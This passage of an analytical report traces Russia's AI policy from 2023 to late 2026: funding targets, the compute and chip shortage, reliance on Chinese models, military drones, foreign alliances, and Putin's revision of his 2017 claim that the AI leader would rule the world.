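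The economic target is the hardest to define. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said in February 2024 that AI had brought an economic effect of about one trillion rubles and would bring more than ten trillion by the end of the decade, according to a report copied by News Sniffer. The Institute of the Information Society, a Russian research body, put the expected gain at "up to" 11.2 trillion (*Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024)). Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said a similar figure depended on "maximum investments", according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. By November 2025 Putin was saying that AI's contribution should exceed 11 trillion, treating what had been an optimistic upper estimate as a minimum. That figure is nearly 200 times the planned volume of AI services, so almost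 all of the gain would have to come from savings and extra output at the companies that use AI, which have a strong incentive to overstate their gains.

Two weeks after the decree, in his address to parliament on 29 February, Putin called for at least a tenfold increase in the total capacity of Russian supercomputers by 2030. He had ordered the government to fund supercomputers in September 2023, and in the November speech he had asked for far more capacity and better access for researchers. In the February address he also promised at least 700 billion rubles over six years for Data Economy, a national project that started in 2025 and covers communications, digital government and data platforms as well as AI.

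In *Russia-China Alliance Would Build Artificial Intelligence For Dictators*, Ben Dubow (2023) called the 2023 plans necessary but "wholly insufficient". He pointed out that the state had allocated 5.2 billion rubles, about $57 million, to AI research for 2024, and that the American government had spent some fifty times as much in 2022. He expected Russia to end up as China's junior partner. He also noted that China's rules let a chatbot refuse at most 5 percent of sensitive questions, and he was certain that the Russian models of the time would fail such a test. The limit is useful to a censor because people who keep getting refusals will look for a foreign chatbot.

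### A task force and nuclear power

In his AI Journey speech of 19 November 2025, Putin said that leading countries, and not only large companies, were now competing to have their own foundation models, and that investment was going mainly into computing power and the energy to run it (TASS, *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*). He wanted Russian specialists to train and control the country's models at every stage. *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (Bryanski, 2025) reports that he warned against too much regulation but said that national security and intelligence work should use only Russian models, so that data would not leave the country.

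The task force was an admission that the existing arrangements had not worked. The government had an analytical centre for AI under the digital ministry, but it lacked the authority to manage the industry, as the law firm KKMP explains in *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025). The new body would set tasks and check the results. Putin also ordered a national plan for adopting generative AI, and wanted AI assistants and agents in most management and production processes by 2030. Ministries had to report on their use of AI in March 2026. The speed of adoption would count towards each region's annual digital rating, so regional officials will probably report high adoption.

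For electricity, Putin turned to nuclear power, a field in which Russia is strong. He said Russia was perhaps the only country already making and using small nuclear power plants, and he planned to mass-produce them, on land and afloat, close to where the computing was needed. Nuclear Engineering International also reported his plan for 38 large reactors, mostly in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East, with almost as much total capacity as all of Russia's existing nuclear plants.

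The reactors would take nearly two decades, too late for the AI targets set for 2030. Location is less of a problem than it seems, because a company can train a model in Siberia and answer users' questions from a data centre nearer to Moscow. Even with enough power, the data centres would still need chips.

### How far behind Russia is

Russia has far less computing power than the United States. The campus of Elon Musk's company xAI outside Memphis alone runs at 1.3 gigawatts, while all the data centres in Russia together have between 1.2 and 1.7 gigawatts, according to bne IntelliNews. Most of the Russian centres also do ordinary work such as storing files. Around Moscow, where most of the developers are, utility companies have no power to spare and refuse to connect new data centres.

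In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that made up roughly 11 percent of Russia's capacity. Full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected cloud customer data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Russia's best-known AI supercomputers, including Yandex's Chervonenkis and Sberbank's Christofari, predate the main sanctions and use Nvidia's A100 and older V100 chips. Chervonenkis, the strongest, has dropped out of the world's top hundred, according to a commentary on the Chinese portal Ifeng (2026). Replacements are scarce. The Atlantic Council cites a Wall Street Journal finding that imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84 percent below their pre-war level. That figure misses some shipments through third countries, but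 the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that these grey-market imports also fell, from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. Russia's own Baikal accelerators should appear around 2029 or 2030, and they already lag behind Nvidia's current products.

Russia also trails the United States in AI investment, though the usual comparison overstates the gap. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expected to spend $635 billion to $665 billion on capital projects in 2026. All Russian companies together had $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware. The American total is at least 250 times as large, but it includes buildings and equipment with other uses. If only a tenth of it went on AI chips, that would still be at least 25 times the Russian figure.

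Evidence on the quality of the models is more limited. According to the Ifeng commentary, Yandex's internal tests found that YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched high-end commercial models on more than 60 percent of tasks specific to Russian, but a company's own tests are weak evidence. In independent tests by Novaya Gazeta Europe, GigaChat failed at fairly basic tasks. Neither result is a standard benchmark score that would allow a precise comparison with the leading American and Chinese models. Stanford University's 2024 ranking of national AI strength, which covers research, talent, investment, infrastructure and policy, put Russia 28th out of 36 countries.

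Customers' choices are probably a better guide. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's models processed only 54 percent of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on Yandex's own platform for businesses. Qwen had 21.2 percent, the Chinese model DeepSeek 13.5 percent and an open model from OpenAI 7.5 percent, according to figures from the newspaper Kommersant reported in Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). Chinese models are cheaper and easier to pay for, which partly explains their share. Their quality in Russian has also changed since January 2025, when The Moscow Times (2025) cited GigaChat's developers, who found Qwen "nearly unusable in Russian".

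Yandex's models are partly Chinese. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, which store what it has learned. According to Yandex's documentation, the company started from Qwen's weights instead of random ones, which made a full training cycle about ten times faster. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that the models of T-Bank, the telecoms company MTS and the retailer Wildberries also build on Qwen. GigaChat was the exception, though its developers took inspiration from the design of DeepSeek V3. Unlike a model that only borrows a design, one that starts from Qwen's weights keeps much of what Qwen learned from data that Alibaba selected, which should worry Putin by his own argument of 2023.

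The government has in effect accepted the use of foreign components in Russian models. The AI law that Putin signed in July 2026 has a strict category of sovereign models and a looser one of "national" models, which may use foreign open components. A source told RBC that Sberbank's model qualifies as sovereign, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026).

### Explanations and replies

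Analysts agree that Russia is short of hardware but differ on the causes. Dubow blames Putin's own decisions, above all the war, which drove out specialists, strained the budget and brought the sanctions. GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"* (2023) adds political control as a cause, since the Kremlin distrusted Yandex, largely left it out of its AI planning and sent the work to state-owned firms such as Sberbank. *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (Ostrovsky, 2026) concludes that the state's efforts to train more people, including a new AI faculty at Moscow State University with 72 students in its first year, do little about the hardware shortage. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the Russian software company InfoWatch, objects to the new law because she thinks it will cement a monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex and leave the country further behind.

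Russian officials answer that few countries have their own models. Putin said so in 2023, naming GigaChat, YandexGPT and two image generators, TASS reported. In 2026 Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information policy, went further and counted three countries in the race: China, the United States and Russia. According to a science ministry notice, the federal AI project produced 165 articles in leading journals in 2024, against a target of 90. Putin's claim is fair if "own" includes models that began as Chinese ones, but Boyarsky's is very hard to reconcile with Russia's rank of 28th.

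In September 2026, Gref said that Russian models were about half a year behind Chinese ones, and Chinese models about as far behind American ones (the technology magazine Computerra, 2026). He attributed the gap to a shortage of computing power, saying that Chinese developers can run many experiments at once and so find better designs and training methods sooner. In other respects, he considered Russian work just as good. At a security conference the same month, Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed that Russia was behind, and participants expected the gap to widen for lack of computing power (the radio station Business FM, 2026).

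A gap of only half a year is possible even for a country with so few chips, though Gref has a product to sell and therefore a reason to understate it. Chinese companies publish many of their models and designs, and a follower who can copy them doesn't have to repeat every failed experiment. A country can stay fairly close this way as long as the others keep publishing, but it will find it very hard to overtake them. It also needs hardware to run what it copies, and in May 2026 Sberbank said it was looking for Chinese chips to power GigaChat.

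## Weapons, foreign partners and the revised claim, up to November 2026

The Russian army has used far more drones in Ukraine than most people expected in 2017. Putin told students that year that drones would fight future wars and that a side without drones would have to surrender. The war in Ukraine supports the first prediction much better than the second.

### Drones in Ukraine

In his address to parliament on 1 March 2018, Putin presented an underwater drone that could carry a nuclear warhead, later named Poseidon, as one of several answers to American missile defence. After the invasion of Ukraine he talked more about cheap drones that an army can use up by the thousand. In September 2024 he said that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that Russia planned to make nearly ten times as many in 2024. In June 2025 he said Russia was forming unmanned systems troops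 as a separate branch of the armed forces, as Ukraine had done in 2024. By November 2025 the Russian branch had a command and regular units.

AI has played a smaller part in the war than drones have. Most attack drones still have a human pilot, who steers by video over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Because jamming can cut the radio link, engineers on both sides have added software that keeps a drone on its target at the end of its flight. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and choose targets by itself, using a computing module from Nvidia. The service works for one side in the war, but it did publish a list of the drone's parts. If the report is right, Russia has used roughly the kind of weapon that campaigners want to ban, and built it around an American chip that sanctions were supposed to keep out.

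Neither Russia nor Ukraine has surrendered for lack of drones. Both armies constantly lose drones and build more, and their soldiers keep fighting when the drones are gone. The drone war has mostly been a contest in production, whereas Putin's 2017 forecast assumed something like a decisive battle between machines. The war has also reached Russia's AI industry. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones damaged the Sber and Yandex data centres.

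### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 26 November 2026 Putin warned the AI Journey conference that, as systems become more autonomous and AI agents appear, AI could become "an even more powerful tool" in human hands, for creation and for harm, including in the military sphere. The quotation comes from the state news agency RIA Novosti. Its headline replaced *orudie* (tool) with *oruzhie* (weapon), which made him sound more alarming than he was.

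His diplomats have opposed most proposed remedies. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there need consensus, so one state can block a treaty. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and opposes a new binding agreement. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 to ask the Secretary-General for a report on these weapons, and Russia was one of the four. A year later the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for consultations in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea voting against.

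Russia's position has some merit. Governments have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon, the United States has also resisted a treaty, and Putin never promised a ban. But a vote against a report is harder to defend than a vote against a treaty. Russia objected that a second forum would undermine the Geneva talks, where it has a veto.

### BRICS, China and a growing number of alliances

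Putin set out his plans for foreign partners in his AI Journey speech of 11 December 2024. According to the Kremlin's transcript, he expected progress in machine reasoning to lead to strong AI, and he wanted Russians to be "equal participants" in the global race to create it. He also wanted Russia to lead "not only in matters of creation, but also in the scale of using" AI, and to use AI to strengthen its defence.

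Putin offered the countries of the "Global South and East" advice, technical help and generative models in their own languages. In 2017 he had promised to share Russian know-how if Russia became the leader in AI. Now he offered it without that condition, when Russia had much less to share than the United States or China.

Two alliances began at that conference. Both involved BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that started with Brazil, Russia, India and China. One alliance, the AI Alliance Network, brings together national AI associations. Gref said 15 associations had agreed to join and 13 were ready to sign that day. Dawn (2024) reported that the members came from Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and from countries outside BRICS such as Serbia and Indonesia. The network was meant to help its members do joint research on technology and regulation and sell AI products in one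 another's markets.

Russia's sovereign wealth fund launched the other alliance, which is for companies. Fana's *Russia announces BRICS+AI alliance* (2024) put its membership at more than 20 companies from Russia, China, India, Brazil, Iran and the United Arab Emirates.

The AI Alliance Network has since grown to 28 organisations, 11 of which joined in November 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *The second AI Alliance Network meeting highlights major wins, signals broader expansion* (2025), which used material from the conference organisers. One of its projects is AI Horizons, an international study of how AI might develop. In Arab News' *AI Alliance Network expands to shape a shared AI future*, a participant complained that Western academics had shaped the agenda and left many nations behind. A forecasting study may be useful, but partners can do one without sharing chips or model weights.

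Putin announced an international AI alliance in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 28 May 2026, at least Russia's third in eighteen months. He was there for a session on AI with the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Eurasian Economic Forum, *Bakytzhan Sagintayev*, 2026). *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026) reported that the alliance would unite leading business and scientific minds from several countries. Samaa TV's *Putin sees AI as key battleground for global economic leadership* reported that he also proposed a high-level AI summit in Russia for the following year.

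| Body | Launch | Who takes part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance Network | Moscow, December 2024 | National AI associations and research institutions | Joint research, work on regulation, access to markets |
| BRICS+AI alliance | Moscow, December 2024 | Companies from six BRICS countries | Joint development of AI |
| BRICS AI Industry Collaboration Network | Shanghai, July 2025 | Businesses in BRICS countries | Industrial cooperation |
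| International AI alliance | Astana, May 2026 (announced) | Businesses and scientists from several countries | International cooperation on AI |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Shanghai, July 2026 | 29 founding states, including Russia | Global AI governance |

China is the most important of Russia's foreign partners in AI, and its partnership with Russia is the most unequal. At the December 2024 conference, Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, said that his institute would sign a memorandum with Sberbank on joint research and industrial projects. In instructions published at the New Year, Putin told the government and Sberbank to develop cooperation with China on AI.

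But China was also building its own institutions. It launched the BRICS industry network in July 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). A year later it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, after failing to get formal approval in 2025. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Putin had said something similar about monopoly in 2017, but Xi also had an organisation, which Russia was joining.

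China gains customers for its models and diplomatic support for its organisation. Russian companies gain open Chinese models, which they could download without any alliance. Their main shortage is chips, and Sberbank was still looking for Chinese ones in May 2026, well over a year after Putin's order. The reason may be scarcity rather than policy, since Chinese developers are short of advanced chips themselves. The BRICS leaders' statement on AI governance of July 2025 supports easier access to "AI technology and critical components", but it does not oblige anyone to deliver them.

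### The Kremlin meeting of April 2026

On 10 April 2026 Putin met officials and the heads of Russian technology companies in the Kremlin. The meeting produced an AI commission, five months after he called for a task force to coordinate work on AI. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026) reports that he tied AI to Russia's competitiveness and technological independence. *Putin orders major AI project* (2026) reports that he also set 2030 as the target for bringing AI into every sector, including industry, logistics, energy and education.

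Putin wanted Russians to carry out the full cycle of developing and training foundation models without relying on foreign algorithm libraries, according to www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026). This was his strictest demand, and he linked the work to national defence. Government agencies would have to demonstrate working algorithms in public instead of filing paper reports, which seems a sensible response to years of targets that measured effort.

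Taken literally, the demand about libraries is nearly impossible to meet. Most developers worldwide train models with PyTorch, an open-source library that began at the American company Meta, and several of Russia's best-known models started from Chinese weights. The AI law of July 2026 was more realistic because it allows some foreign components.

### The speech of 26 November 2026

Putin came to the 2026 AI Journey conference with Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan. The evening before, the two men had visited an exhibition in the Kremlin, mostly of military technology, according to the newspaper Kommersant. At Sberbank they spent an hour and a half looking at the exhibits, including a new version of the robot Green, before going on stage.

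Putin proposed a new version of the national AI strategy that would run to 2036, *Izvestia* reported. The current version sets targets for 2030. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), the fullest English summary of the speech, shows that much of it was about dependence. Putin said that Russia must not be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. He wanted Russians to set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of their own foundation models. He also wanted an independent base of data centres, power grids and cooling systems, with large and small nuclear plants to supply the electricity.

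The fear of a switch-off is reasonable for some kinds of AI and not for others. A foreign company can cut off a chatbot or cloud service that Russians reach over the internet. If a Russian company has already downloaded a Chinese open model, the developer can't switch it off, though it can stop publishing better ones. Chips are an intermediate case, because the ones in Russian data centres keep working but wear out, and sanctions make them hard to replace.

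He suggested that smartphones should show users a window for choosing between AI apps, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported, which would presumably help Russian assistants compete with foreign ones. He also repeated his 2023 argument that models carry foreign values, this time saying that the "sovereignty of our thinking" was at stake, according to Kommersant. He asked public bodies and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models.

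The day before, state-owned Sputnik had described a Russian initiative at the United Nations as a challenge to the "Western grip" on AI. The speech and the initiative share a complaint about foreign control, although the speech was mostly about what Russia should build at home.

Putin also discussed a newer subject, AI agents. He said that they were becoming participants in public and business relations and forming an "agent economy". He called for legal norms for them, and Infox.ru reported his view that real specialists would need to be able to manage dozens of agents. Such norms will have to specify which actions an agent may take without a person's approval and who pays when it does damage. Russia's voluntary code of ethics already reserves moral choices for people, but an agent that orders supplies or refuses a customer makes many small decisions that people would not think of as moral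 choices.

According to the magazine Profile, he also warned about the "shadow" use of AI at work, which usually means that employees use tools their employer has not approved and may enter confidential data into them. Yet he opposed "excessive prohibitions". He said Russia had to protect the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, but that trying to block the technology "just cannot be done". This is consistent with Russia's position in the weapons talks. It fits less well with his demand that nobody should ever be able to use AI against Russia's interests, because a country that wants that protection normally has to accept some limits itself.

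### What Putin revised

Infox.ru and RBC gave the speech opposite headlines. RBC was right to call it a revision, judging by Putin's words as quoted by the news agency Prime. After recalling the old remark, he said the situation had changed radically and that owning even the newest generation of AI "no longer guarantees either technological superiority or sustainable long-term development". To lead, he said, a country must get people and autonomous systems to work together as harmoniously as possible, and rebuild its management, production, economy and social services for that purpose.

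The revision is narrower than it may look. By saying "no longer", Putin implied that the old claim was true when he made it, so he was not admitting a mistake. In 2017 he spoke of whoever becomes the leader in AI, and in 2026 of whoever owns the newest AI, which a country might do by buying or copying it. Someone could accept both statements by defining the leader as the country that uses AI best. He still wanted Russia to build advanced models and be at the forefront, but he now treats such models as necessary but not sufficient.

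What he dropped was the prize. The leader in the new version gets technological superiority and steady development, and nobody rules the world.

### A better argument or a weaker position

Putin may have changed his view because he understands the technology better. Horowitz's 2018 comparison of AI with electricity is useful here. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained fairly little until they rearranged the factory around small motors. If AI is similar, the country with the best model could gain less from it than a country that reorganises faster. Putin had been moving towards this view for years. In November 2021, before the wartime sanctions, he said that the winners of global competition were those who made better use of technology, and in December 2024 he put the scale of AI's use alongside its creation. On 1 October 2026 he said that the world had yet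 to learn to live and work with AI, Vedomosti reported.

This view also suits a country that is behind. If the newest models decide everything, Russia has a serious problem, but if organisation matters as much, it can still hope to compete. Putin's complaints at the conference fit this view. He said that the most advanced models cost more and more, that giant computing centres were going up, and that overcoming these barriers would take huge new investments. He added that commercial success was probably not guaranteed and that banks lending to such projects were taking risks. Gref, whose bank lends to companies and builds AI, said on the same day that the AI bubble was deflating smoothly and posed no risk of a financial crisis.

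Russia's shortage of people may matter too. According to Vedomosti, Putin said that AI could help the country overcome its limited population. He had raised the same worry with the students in 2017. AI that does ordinary work would ease the shortage more than a record-breaking model that few companies use.

The main evidence against the explanation from weakness is that Putin publicly describes Russia as strong in AI. On 19 November 2026, a week before the speech, he met Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and told reporters afterwards that Russia had a global advantage in AI. RT's Russian service reported the claim without supporting figures. At AI Journey he said that Russian researchers were among the most cited in the world. But a president risks little by boasting, and only two months earlier Gref had said that Russian models were behind.

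Putin's spending priorities don't show whether he now thinks the newest AI is less decisive than he once did. He still wants Russian foundation models, data centres and reactors, which seems odd if he has changed his mind, but he has a separate reason for wanting them. A country that fears a foreign supplier could switch off its AI needs its own systems, even if they are only second or third best.

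Each explanation probably accounts for part of the change. The emphasis on using AI well is older than the wartime sanctions and has good arguments behind it, so weakness alone can't explain it. But Putin repeated the claim about ruling the world in 2019, when Russia could still buy the best chips, and withdrew it when the cost of leading had risen far beyond what Russia could afford. The new strategy's targets for 2036 should give better evidence. If they are mainly about how companies and ministries work, he has taken his revision seriously, but if they are mainly about bigger models and more computing power, the old claim still guides policy.
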